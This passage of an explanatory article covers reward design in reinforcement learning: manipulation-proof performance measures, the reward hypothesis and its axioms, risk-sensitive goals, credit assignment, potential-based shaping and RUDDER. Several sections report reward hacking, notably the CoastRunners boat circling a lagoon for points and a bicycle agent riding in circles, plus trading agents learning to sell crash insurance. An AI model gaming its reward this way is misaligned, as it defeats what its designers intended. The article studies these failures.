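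All four utility functions in the repeated coin bet belong to the power utility family. Wealth itself corresponds to ρ = 0, which describes an investor who is indifferent to risk. The square root of wealth corresponds to ρ = 0.5, the logarithm to ρ = 1 (as a limit, because the formula divides by 1 − ρ), and −1/W to ρ = 2.

Under power utility, a higher return always improves the score, so managers no longer have an incentive to give away large gains. The perfect stock picker would lower Θ by discarding profits above 46 percent. When ρ is above 1, the penalty for a loss grows without limit as the loss approaches 100 percent, so selling too much insurance against a crash lowers the score. In the three-year market with ρ = 3, the index scores 1.8 percent and the manager's fund 1.6 percent, which is the reverse of their ranking by Sharpe ratio.

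Averaging removes the incentive to gamble after a loss, because each period adds its own term to the sum and earlier results don't affect the value of later ones. If returns are independent from one period to the next, the best strategy therefore keeps a constant share of wealth in the stock. In the four-quarter example with ρ = 3, applying the measure to annual returns reverses the strategies' order by Sharpe ratio. It gives 2.1 percent for holding the stock, 1.6 percent for maximising the six-month ratio twice and −1.2 percent for maximising the one-year ratio.

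The same property makes the measure convenient as a reward. After each period, an agent can receive

((1 + rₜ)/(1 + fₜ))^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ)

This reward depends only on the latest return and the risk-free rate, so the agent doesn't need the running averages that the exact Sharpe reward requires. Over a fixed number of periods without discounting, a higher sum of these rewards always means a higher Θ.

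### The assumptions behind the measure

The 2007 paper shows that a manipulation-proof measure exists only under certain conditions. One of them is easy to see in the example of an index with a return of 15 percent. For an unskilled manager to have no way of raising the expected score, the index must already be the best portfolio for an investor with the chosen ρ. In that market, this requires

ρ = (0.15 − 0.05) / 0.15² ≈ 4.4

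With ρ = 3, a manager could raise the expected score from 6.6 to 7.4 percent a year by borrowing to invest 148 percent of the fund's value in the index. This takes no skill, but it isn't deceptive if ρ = 3 correctly describes the investor, since that investor would want to borrow. If the investor is more cautious than ρ = 3 implies, the manager gets a better score by taking more risk than the investor wants.

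If puts cost more than the risk justifies for an investor with the chosen ρ, selling some of them will raise the expected score. The measure then rewards a real profit, but an investor who wants to pay only for good forecasts would still have to separate that profit from profit earned by skill.

Returns should also be independent over time for the average to represent the investor's final wealth. The measure scores each period separately, so it can miss the benefit of a position that loses money now but protects against poor opportunities later.

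### What the designer still has to choose

The most important choice is ρ, which sets how heavily the measure penalizes risk. A fund that constantly keeps twice its value in the index has the same Sharpe ratio over short periods as the index itself. With ρ = 2, the fund scores higher than the index, 11.0 percent against 7.8 percent. With ρ = 5, it scores lower, −2.5 percent against 4.4 percent. Unlike the Sharpe ratio, the measure can therefore be used to choose how much to invest, but only after someone has decided how much risk is acceptable.

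Maillard reports that Goetzmann and colleagues used values of 2 or 3 in their examples and that Morningstar, which rates funds, uses 3 in a similar measure. Economists generally consider values from 2 to 10 or more to be realistic.

A low ρ may do little to discourage crash risk. Maillard calculates that, for normally distributed returns, the measure subtracts a penalty of ρσ²/2 from the average return, where σ is the volatility. With ρ = 3 and a volatility of 21 percent a year, the penalty is about 6.5 percentage points. Maillard finds that if the returns are instead lopsided towards losses, with a skewness of −1 (a normal distribution has a skewness of zero), the penalty grows by only about 3 percent, or 0.2 points a year. A manager who earns more than that in extra option premiums could still score higher. The extra penalty for skewness is much larger when volatility or ρ is high.

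No formula can penalise a crash that hasn't happened yet. In years without a crash, the manager's fund in the three-year market scores 6.8 percent with ρ = 3, while the index scores 5.4 percent. The measure ranks them correctly only if the record contains crashes about as often as they occur. A trading agent trained on a calm period can therefore learn to sell puts under this reward too. The measure also relies on honestly reported returns, so it wouldn't have exposed Integral's false valuations.

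Paying managers according to a good measure creates a further problem. Suppose a manager with no skill makes a fair bet every year that gains 10 percent with probability 10/11 and otherwise loses everything. The manager has a 62 percent chance of reporting five straight years of 10 percent gains. The expected score is terrible, but most investors would see an excellent record and might pay a large bonus before the loss occurred.

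*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that unskilled managers can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance. They can collect a sizable part of the fees intended for skilled managers, even if investors delay payment, reclaim past bonuses or impose penalties for poor results.

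## The claim that every goal can be written as a sum of rewards

Log returns and power-utility scores split easily into daily rewards, but the Sharpe ratio splits exactly only if the agent's state includes running statistics. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward that the agent receives at each step. If he is right, a designer whose reward misses the goal only needs to find a better reward, but otherwise some goals need a different method.

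### Two readings of the hypothesis

The hypothesis is nearly trivial if the reward only has to make the desired policy the best one. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) points out that a designer who wants a fixed, deterministic policy can give a reward of +1 for every action that policy chooses and −1 for any other. But the designer then has to know the right action in every state, so the agent has nothing left to work out.

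A few goals cannot be written as a sum of rewards even on this easy reading. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if two actions are both optimal in a state, so is any mixture of them. A Markovian reward therefore cannot express "always walk in the same direction" while leaving the direction open. If always going left and always going right are both optimal, then both actions are optimal in every state, so zigzagging is optimal too. A Markovian reward also cannot make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be just as good.

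On a stricter reading, the reward has to rank all policies as the designer would. This matters because training often stops before it reaches the best policy. Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 decisions a day. One half-trained policy takes a slightly longer aisle ten times, while another makes only one mistake, driving off the loading dock on its last move. With +1 for each right action and −1 for each wrong one, the first policy scores 80 and the second 98. A perfect policy scores 100, so the reward has the right optimum, but an algorithm that stops early may well choose the policy that drives off the dock.

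### The axioms behind a sum of rewards

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals satisfy the stricter reading. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are records of everything the agent observed and did, and between gambles over histories. Their first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

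- Completeness: for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C at the same odds.

If preferences obey these axioms, each history h has a utility u(h), and the designer always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The designer could then give the agent a reward equal to the change in u after every step, and the rewards would add up to the utility of the whole history. But each reward might depend on everything that has happened so far, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

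A Markovian reward requires a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take two histories A and B and put the same step t in front of each. The difference in their utility must shrink by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on the step:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of zero, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t alone. The equation becomes

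u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

This is a reward now plus the discounted value of the rest. Repeating the calculation for each step gives a cumulative reward, with a discount factor that may vary between steps. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences can be written in this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. They have also published a computer-checked version of the proof.

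Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from a simpler condition, memorylessness, under which the past never changes which future the designer prefers. The resulting formula is almost the same, but the multiplier can exceed 1, so later rewards may count for more than earlier ones. A stronger condition, additivity, fixes the multiplier at 1 and gives a plain sum of rewards.

The fifth axiom rules out goals for which the best next step depends on what has already happened. In the two-step game from Nägele and colleagues, where the goal is to maximise the smaller of two rewards, the agent should gamble after a first reward of +1 and play safe after −1. Its preferences obey the first four axioms, because it maximises the expected value of a number assigned to each history, but they violate the fifth, because the first reward reverses its preference between the two options that follow.

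### Goals that break the older axioms

The first four axioms also exclude some goals that people hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions the completeness axiom, because a person may be unable to rank happiness against justice. A designer who writes a single reward still has to decide how much weight to give each.

They also argue that independence excludes goals that are sensitive to risk, and cite a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. In each choice, both options include an 89 percent chance of the same outcome, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second.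 The choices are otherwise identical, so independence requires the same preference in both. Bowling and colleagues reply to such evidence that people's behaviour is distinct from their goals.

Independence allows some caution but rules out limits on an average. The player who maximises the expected square root of wealth in the repeated coin bet is cautious and obeys all four axioms. But suppose a delivery firm wants the highest average profit with average emissions of at most 1 tonne. Plan A earns 5 and emits 1 tonne, while plan B earns 10 and emits 2, so the firm has to choose A. Now suppose the firm flips a coin and carries out its plan only on heads, earning and emitting nothing on tails. Plan B then averages a profit of 5 and emissions of 1 tonne, while plan A averages a profit of only 2.5, so the firm now prefers B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained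 goals can violate both independence and continuity.

### Several objectives and one reward

Many tasks have several objectives. Bowling and colleagues mention a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Skalse and Abate prove that when each objective has its own reward, a single Markovian reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on those rewards only if a weighted sum of them gives the same ranking.

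Suppose one taxi policy scores 10 for punctuality and 0 for energy use, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third mixes the two and scores 5 on each. A designer who judges a policy by its weaker score prefers the third. But under any weighted sum, the third policy's score is halfway between the other two, so it can't beat both.

The general proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, as Karwowski and colleagues did to explain Goodhart's law. A policy's score on any Markovian reward is a linear function of those coordinates. If a single reward reproduces a ranking based on k separate scores, two policies with the same k scores must also have the same score on the single reward. A linear function that can't change while k other linear functions stay fixed must be a weighted sum of them plus a constant. The economist John Harsanyi proved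 a similar theorem in 1955 about combining the preferences of a group's members.

Except in degenerate cases, the result excludes several goals that designers might well choose, such as using a second reward only to break ties in the first, meeting as many thresholds as possible, and maximising one reward subject to a minimum on another.

### A sure 5 or an even chance of 11

Skalse and Abate's second main result concerns risk aversion over total reward. In their example, one policy reliably earns 5 and another earns 11 or nothing with equal probability. An agent that maximizes expected reward takes the gamble, which averages 5.5, but a designer might prefer the sure 5.

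Taking square roots gives the cautious answer, since √5 is 2.24 and half of √11 is 1.66. For a single payment, the designer can set the reward to the square root of the payment. This fails when payments accumulate. Two payments of 5 would give a total reward of 4.47, while one payment of 11 would give only 3.32, so the agent would prefer a total of 10 to a total of 11.

Giving the payments other reward values doesn't work either. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markovian rewards rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one reward's total is a rescaled and shifted version of the other's. Rescaling and shifting never change a choice between gambles, so they can't make an agent cautious.

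For example, an agent might repeatedly choose among three actions that pay 0, 5 and 11. The designer wants a new reward that still ranks sequences by their original totals but makes the safe action, which pays 5, more attractive. Successive steps have weights of 1, γ, γ² and so on. When γ is at least 0.5, the agent can pick out steps whose weights add up to any share of the total weight, just as binary digits can represent any number between 0 and 1. Some sequence of 11s and 0s therefore puts exactly 5/11 of the weight on the 11s and has the same total as taking 5 every time. The new reward has to preserve this tie. If it still pays 0 and 11 for the two extreme actions, it must pay 5/11 × 11 = 5 for the safe one, so the designer can't make that action more attractive. The full proof applies the same argument to sequences built from every pair of steps.

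Skalse and Abate leave open whether the discount factor has to be at least 0.5, but some lower limit is necessary. With γ = 0.1, the first step at which two sequences differ outweighs everything after it, so rewards of 0, 7 and 11 rank all sequences in the same order as 0, 5 and 11. Yet only with the first set of rewards would the agent prefer taking the middle action every time to a coin toss between the two extremes. Few designers would accept such a short horizon.

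The theorem is consistent with using the log return as a reward, because the logarithm of final wealth is already a sum. The difficulty arises when the designer wants to maximize a curved function of a sum.

### Plans that the agent abandons

Another problem with some risk-sensitive goals is that an agent may make the best plan and later have a reason to drop it. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) defines time consistency as the requirement that a policy that is optimal at the start stays optimal at every later decision.

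A goal that penalizes variance may not be expressible as a sum of rewards. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The goal is to maximize the total reward's mean minus four times its variance.

| Policy | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
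| Choose the opposite of the first reward | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The better plan is to choose the opposite of the first reward. If the first reward is 1, the plan is to choose 0. But once that reward is known, neither option has any variance, so an agent that recalculates chooses 1 and gets a total of 2. It also chooses 1 after a first reward of 0. An agent that recalculates therefore follows the policy that scores only 0.5 when evaluated from the start.

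Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to the fifth axiom, but the goal also violates independence. A guaranteed total of 2 is better than a guaranteed total of 1, yet a coin toss between 2 and 1 scores 0.5, which is worse than a coin toss between 1 and 1.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10 percent. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk* (Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib, 2026) compares two plans. The cautious plan earns 20 with 99 percent probability and −110 otherwise. The aggressive plan earns 40 with 90 percent probability and −100 otherwise. The aggressive plan has the higher mean, 26 against 18.7, but its worst tenth averages −100. The cautious plan's worst tenth combines the 1 percent at −110 with 9 percent at 20, which averages 7. The designer has to choose the percentage carefully, because the cautious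 plan looks worse if only the worst 1 percent counts.

CVaR can also lead an agent to abandon its plan. Suppose a coin toss pays 20 on heads and, on tails, offers a choice between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The agent's goal is to maximize the average of the worst half of outcomes. Before the toss, the worst half is everything that can follow tails, so the agent plans to gamble, because the gamble averages 5.5 and the safe option pays 5. After tails, the agent considers only the worst half of the remaining outcomes, which is 0 for the gamble and 5 for the safe option, so it takes the 5.

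Moghimi and colleagues note that an agent maximising CVaR can become indifferent to all its options once it has accumulated enough reward. For example, if heads offered a choice between 20 and 30, the worst half of outcomes would be the same either way, so CVaR would give the agent no reason to choose 30.

One remedy is to apply the risk measure separately at every step, working backwards from the end. In the coin-toss example, the agent would plan to take the 5 and keep to that plan, but it would no longer maximise the average of the worst half of final totals, which was the designer's goal. Mirzanejad and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between a goal that is easy to compute and one that is faithful to what the designer wants.

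### The computing cost of caution

For an ordinary reward, a planner can work backwards from the end, one state at a time, because the best continuation doesn't depend on how the agent arrived. A variance penalty removes this shortcut. Suppose a coin toss pays $16 on heads. On tails, the agent is offered $3, $5, $8 and $14 in turn and can accept or refuse each. To reduce the variance to zero, it must accept offers that total exactly $16.

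With four offers, the solution (3 + 5 + 8) is easy to find. With many large amounts, this is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. The problem is much easier when the amounts are small whole numbers, because a planner can keep a table of every reachable total. In 2011, Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding the policy with the highest mean reward under a variance limit is also NP-hard in general.

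CVaR is also slow to optimise. Mirzanejad and colleagues built a planner that stores, for each state, a ranked summary of the possible totals instead of a single average. On grids of 25 squares with 20 moves, it took a median of 1.7 seconds to solve for the average, 212 seconds for the worst tenth of outcomes and 1,220 seconds for the worst twentieth.

The planner can still miss the best policy. In one test, a player starts with 5 units of money and makes ten favourable bets of up to 5 units each. When the goal was to maximise the average of the worst fifth of outcomes, the planner's policy never bet and always finished with 5 units, yet the planner reported practically no gap between this policy and the best possible one. A policy from earlier research, in the same comparison, averaged 8.2 units in its worst fifth of outcomes and about 25 overall. Mirzanejad and colleagues acknowledge that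 their guarantee formally covers only a simplified version of the goal. A likely cause is that the planner first chooses each action by applying CVaR afresh to the outcomes still ahead, as the agent in the coin-toss example did after tails.

### A richer state and its price

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that the state contained too little information. Skalse and Abate accept that their result on risk has an exception when only one route leads to each state. The state then identifies the whole history, so a designer can choose rewards that add up to any function of the total. Adding the running total to the state has a similar effect in other environments, because the designer can then reward each change in the utility of the total, as in the repeated coin bet. These rewards rank all policies correctly if the designer doesn't discount them.

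CVaR also requires a threshold c. For a total G, the average of the worst share α of outcomes equals

the highest value, over all c, of: c − (average shortfall of G below c) / α

In the coin-toss example, 11 is one of the best thresholds. After tails, the sure 5 falls short of 11 by 6, while the gamble falls short by 0 or 11, an average of 5.5. An agent that minimises the average shortfall therefore gambles, as it originally planned.

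Maximizing this reward produces the best policy, but the reward doesn't rank the other policies correctly. Guaranteed totals of 12 and 15 both have no shortfall below 11, so the agent is indifferent between them, although 15 has the higher CVaR. With the added information in the state, the easy reading of the hypothesis holds for CVaR. The strict reading still fails, because CVaR violates independence regardless of what the state includes.

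Moghimi and colleagues use the running total and the time step to combine risk-sensitive goals with other forms of discounting. With a fixed discount factor, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting describes many human choices better. It can give a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t), so one more step of delay halves the value of an immediate reward but reduces the value of a reward nine steps away by only one eleventh. A person with such preferences might choose $1 today over $1.10 tomorrow, but $1.10 in 366 days over $1 in 365 days.

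An earlier method by Fedus and colleagues applied hyperbolic discounting with a policy that ignored the time step, so its agent discounted future rewards as steeply at every step as at the first. Moghimi and colleagues let the policy depend on the time step. Over three training runs per game, their agent outscored the version that ignored the time step in 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median gain of 18 percent. They also combined three attitudes to risk with two forms of discounting in a small grid with six possible destinations. Each of the six combinations had a different best destination, so designers have to choose the risk attitude and the form of discounting separately.

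Their agent keeps to its plan because it judges every later decision by its preferences at the start. This suits a designer whose preferences are fixed, but not an owner who will want the $1 when day 365 arrives. Risk aversion also fades over long runs if the utility function is smooth. Heavily discounted rewards are small, and a smooth curve is almost straight over a small range, so the agent eventually acts as if indifferent to risk.

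The richer state gives the agent many more combinations to learn about. A grid of 25 squares with 20 time steps and 1,000 possible totals has 500,000. The designer also has to know which facts about the past matter.

Remembering the past doesn't help with goals about what the agent could do. Skalse and Abate give the example of requiring that the agent always be able to return to its starting point. In a known environment, a designer can list the states that allow a return and penalise all the others. The list will be wrong in a different environment, and designers often use reinforcement learning because they don't know the environment in advance.

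Other ways of stating goals also have limits. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 of them, including reward machines, which give the reward a small memory, and linear temporal logic, which describes the order in which events should happen. Each of these two can express goals the other can't. Some of the 17 can express everything the rest can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of those is practical to optimise in general.

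## Rewards that arrive only at the end of an episode

When a goal doesn't split easily into steps, a designer can reward the agent once, for the result at the end of the episode. A chess program that earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss gains nothing by capturing pieces if it loses the game. If a trading agent is rewarded only for its final Sharpe ratio, the designer doesn't have to approximate that ratio each day. An episodic reward can therefore match the goal more closely than any alternative, but it keeps any flaw in the final score. In the repeated coin bet, for example, an agent rewarded with its final wealth still maximizes its expected reward by staking everything.

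The drawback of rewarding an agent only at the end of an episode is that many actions share one number. For example, a stock-trading agent rewarded only with its final Sharpe ratio gets a single number for all its decisions. Working out which earlier actions caused a later reward is a problem researchers call credit assignment.

### How delay slows learning

Most learning algorithms estimate the value of each state, which is the cumulative reward the agent can expect from there. Temporal-difference methods update these estimates after each move, shifting the estimate for the state the agent left towards the reward it just received plus the estimate for the state it reached.

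Suppose an agent walks down a corridor of ten steps and finds a reward of 1 at the end. Its estimates of future reward all start at zero. In the first episode, the first nine moves change nothing, because each leads from one position with an estimate of zero to another, and only the estimate next to the reward rises. The estimate one step further back rises in the second episode, and the estimate at the entrance doesn't rise until the tenth. If each update moves an estimate 10 percent of the way to its target, the estimate next to the reward passes 0.5 after 7 episodes and the one at the entrance after 97.

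Learning is far slower if the agent averages all the targets it has seen for a state, because the early zeros stay in the average. The estimate at the entrance then takes about 8,700 episodes to pass 0.5, and each extra step in the corridor multiplies that number by about 2.7. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct such errors can grow exponentially with the delay of the reward.

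Monte Carlo methods avoid this problem by waiting until the episode ends and using its total reward to update every state visited. In the corridor, one episode is enough to make every estimate correct. But the total reward also depends on everything else that happened in the episode. Suppose an agent makes 100 choices. The first changes the final score by 1 point, while each of the other 99 adds or subtracts a point at random because the agent is still exploring. Those 99 choices give the score a standard deviation of about 10. The agent needs about 800 episodes with each option for the first choice before the 1-point difference is twice its standard error. With nine other choices it would need 72, and with immediate feedback one try of each option would be enough.

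### A bicycle and a boat that went in circles

An obvious remedy is to reward progress along the way. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal but didn't penalise it for heading away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected the reward while facing the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

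In lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) illustrates the mistake with four positions in a row. Each move between positions costs 1, and a final move from the fourth position reaches the goal and earns 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each of these moves between positions that goes towards the goal. An agent that goes straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But moving forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the agent can earn any amount by repeating this for long enough.

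OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports a similar failure in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish the race quickly, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. The researchers trained an agent to maximize the score, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

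DeepMind (2020) treats the boat as another case of a bonus that changed the best policy. But Randløv and Alstrøm added their bonus to a task with a clear goal, so they could repair the bonus and keep the goal. In CoastRunners, the targets were the game's own scoring system, and the designers would first have had to add a reward for finishing.

OpenAI suggested having agents imitate human players, asking people to rate the agent's episodes, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. It also warned that an inferred reward could be wrong in a new setting. For example, an agent that learned from racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might also risk leaving the road where the consequences are serious.

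### Bonuses that cancel out

Adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to do it without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

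F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives a bonus when it moves to a state with a higher potential and a penalty when it moves back. In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a move back earns −1 − 3 = −4. The round trip now earns a total of −2, the same as before the designer added any bonus.

The general proof is a cancelling sum, which Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out for episodes of finite length. Suppose an episode passes through states s₀, s₁, … , s_N and earns a cumulative reward of G without bonuses. The discounted bonuses add up to

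[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same weight. What remains is

G with bonuses = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions can't change Φ(s₀), because the starting state is set before the agent acts. The middle term is zero if the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. In an endless run with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, it approaches zero. From any starting state, the bonuses therefore change every policy's expected total by the same amount, which preserves the ranking of all policies, not only which one is best.

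Daily rewards that add up to the exact Sharpe ratio rely on the same cancellation of intermediate terms as potential-based bonuses. The last term that remains is the objective in the Sharpe case, while potential-based bonuses end at zero so that they add nothing to the objective.

Ng and colleagues also prove that if a bonus for moving between states doesn't have this form, adding it makes a worse policy optimal in at least one environment. A designer who knows the environment well may still be able to use other bonuses safely.

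The requirement that the last state have a potential of zero is easy to overlook. Grześ gives an example in which the agent can end the episode at either of two goals, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering the first goal earns γ × 1,000, and entering the second earns 100 + γ × 10, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting both potentials to zero corrects this. Leaving out the bonus for the final move isn't enough, because the states just before the goals can have the same imbalance. When an episode stops at a time limit, the state it stops in also needs a potential of zero for that final visit.

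### What the theorem doesn't guarantee

The theorem holds for every potential, including useless ones. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. With it, an agent could choose well by looking only one step ahead, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task.

Designers therefore have to guess at a good potential. Ng and colleagues tested one such guess on a grid where each move went in the intended direction 80 percent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Each step gave a reward of −1, so they estimated a state's value as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four flags in order, and the potential rose with the number of flags it had collected. A poor guess can be worse than no bonus. If the goal lies behind a wall, for example, a potential based on straight-line distance draws the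 agent into a dead end, and it may take longer to find the way round.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent that receives shaping bonuses makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives no bonuses but starts with value estimates based on the potential. The bonuses therefore act as an initial guess about values, which experience replaces with enough training. If training stops early, the agent may still act on that guess, and the theorem doesn't limit how badly it then behaves.

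The practical benefit can also be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that on a simulated humanoid robot, potential-based bonuses sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary bonuses, but were much less sensitive to scale. This fits the theorem, since doubling a potential leaves the best policy unchanged, while doubling an ordinary bonus can change it.

Shaping also can't repair a reward that is wrong to begin with. Osei's distance hints for the cleaning robot were potential-based, and they even guided it towards the bin when it was carrying dirt. But because potential-based hints cancel out, they couldn't give delivery an advantage that the sensor reward lacked.

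### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

Shaping keeps the late reward and adds other rewards to it. RUDDER, a method by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, instead divides the late reward among the steps of the episode. They illustrate the problem with a workshop that must decide whether to repair a watch before it knows what the repair and delivery will cost.

The method begins with finished episodes and their total rewards. A neural network processes each episode from the start and learns to predict, after every step, the episode's total. The reward for a step is the change in the prediction at that step. Suppose the agent repairs a watch from a brand that usually brings a $10 profit, but a storm makes delivery more expensive.

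| Event | Predicted total | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | – |
| Agent decides to repair the watch | $10 | +10 |
| Watch leaves the workshop | $10 | 0 |
| Storm delays the delivery | $4 | −6 |
| Customer pays | $4 | 0 |

The rewards add up to the actual profit of $4. The decision earns a reward of 10 immediately, and the cost of the storm is part of the reward for a step that the agent didn't control. To learn whether a brand is worth repairing, the agent can average the first reward over a few watches instead of waiting for the effects of many storms to even out.

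Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that moving rewards within an episode leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as each episode keeps its total. Poor predictions therefore slow learning but don't change the goal. With perfect predictions, the expected future reward is zero after every step, so the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward alone. A perfect potential would have the same effect, but the designer would have to supply it in advance, whereas RUDDER learns its predictions from experience. The new reward isn't Markovian, because even in the ideal case it depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones.

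The network can also give credit to the wrong step. If the final state records that the agent repaired the watch, the network can predict the profit from that record without using the decision that led to the repair, and the last step then gets the reward. One way to prevent this is to give the network only the changes between successive states, so that the repair appears in its input only at the step when it happens.

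In 2018, Arjona-Medina and colleagues reported that RUDDER learned artificial tasks much faster than Monte Carlo methods and exponentially faster than temporal-difference learning and reward shaping. It also raised scores on Atari games, most clearly in those with long delays before rewards.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes later methods that divide the total in other ways. The simplest gives every step an equal share. Another fits step rewards so that their sums come as close as possible to the totals of many episodes. For example, if actions A and B together earn 3, A and C earn 5, and D and B earn 1, then A must be worth 2 more than D, and C 2 more than B. A third method fits the totals using a random sample of steps from each episode, which requires less computation but is less accurate.

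A recent comparison suggests that RUDDER is no longer the fastest method even on its own example. In *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, Selvakumar (2026) simulated a watch-repair task in which one decision determines the profit 50 steps later. The method first tests which parts of the state change more often after one action than after the other. It then marks the steps where those parts change and averages the final profit for each choice made there. Over 20 random seeds, it learned the task in an average of 1,532 episodes, while RUDDER took 3,327. The task suits this method unusually well because it has only two actions, the agent observes everything, and only one decision matters.

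Selvakumar could not run the same statistical test on a language-model agent that carries out tasks in simulated phone apps. Instead, the method gave extra credit to steps in which the agent changed something, such as sending a message. The success rate rose from 35 to 46 percent, but each version was trained only once, so the increase could be due to chance.

### Twelve decisions and one weekly questionnaire

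Delayed rewards also arise in medicine, where researchers can't run thousands of episodes. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent designed for a trial with 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients that is scheduled to begin in autumn 2026. For about half of the patients, the agent will decide twice a day from Monday to Saturday whether to send a suggestion to be active. Its reward is the patient's answer to a weekly questionnaire on how they feel about physical activity. Twelve decisions therefore share one score, and each patient provides only about 36 scores.

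Suggestions can also do harm after a delay. A patient who gets too many may stop finding the app useful, which lowers the questionnaire score a week or more later.

Liu and colleagues compared several agent designs in a simulator based on 28 participants in an earlier study. They ran 200 simulated trials, each with 75 patients, for weak, medium and strong effects of the suggestions. The simplest agent attached the weekly score to the last decision of the week and used its value estimates to pass that information back to earlier decisions. It did no better than sending suggestions at random.

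Adding a potential-based bonus for the patient's opinion of the app made no detectable difference. The bonus gave the agent an earlier signal of harm that would appear in later weeks, but the agent still received it only once a week, as a single value for all 12 decisions.

The only design that beat random sending combined this bonus with reward redistribution. A learned model divided each week's score among the 12 decisions, using information such as the patient's step count in the four hours after each one. The agent then sent more of its suggestions in the morning. The gain was small when suggestions had a weak or medium effect and clear when they had a strong effect. Liu and colleagues chose this design for the real trial.

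The simulator may be biased towards reward redistribution, however, because Liu and colleagues used the same expert causal diagram to build the simulator and to choose the measurements that guide the redistribution. If walking more after a suggestion doesn't improve how real patients feel about exercise, the model may credit the wrong decisions.

Agents also did better with a weekly discount factor of 0.9 than with 0.5. A score five weeks further ahead counts for 59 percent of its value at 0.9 but only 3 percent at 0.5, so an agent with the lower factor largely ignores the slow harm from too many suggestions.

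### Rewarding a clinical agent for its questions

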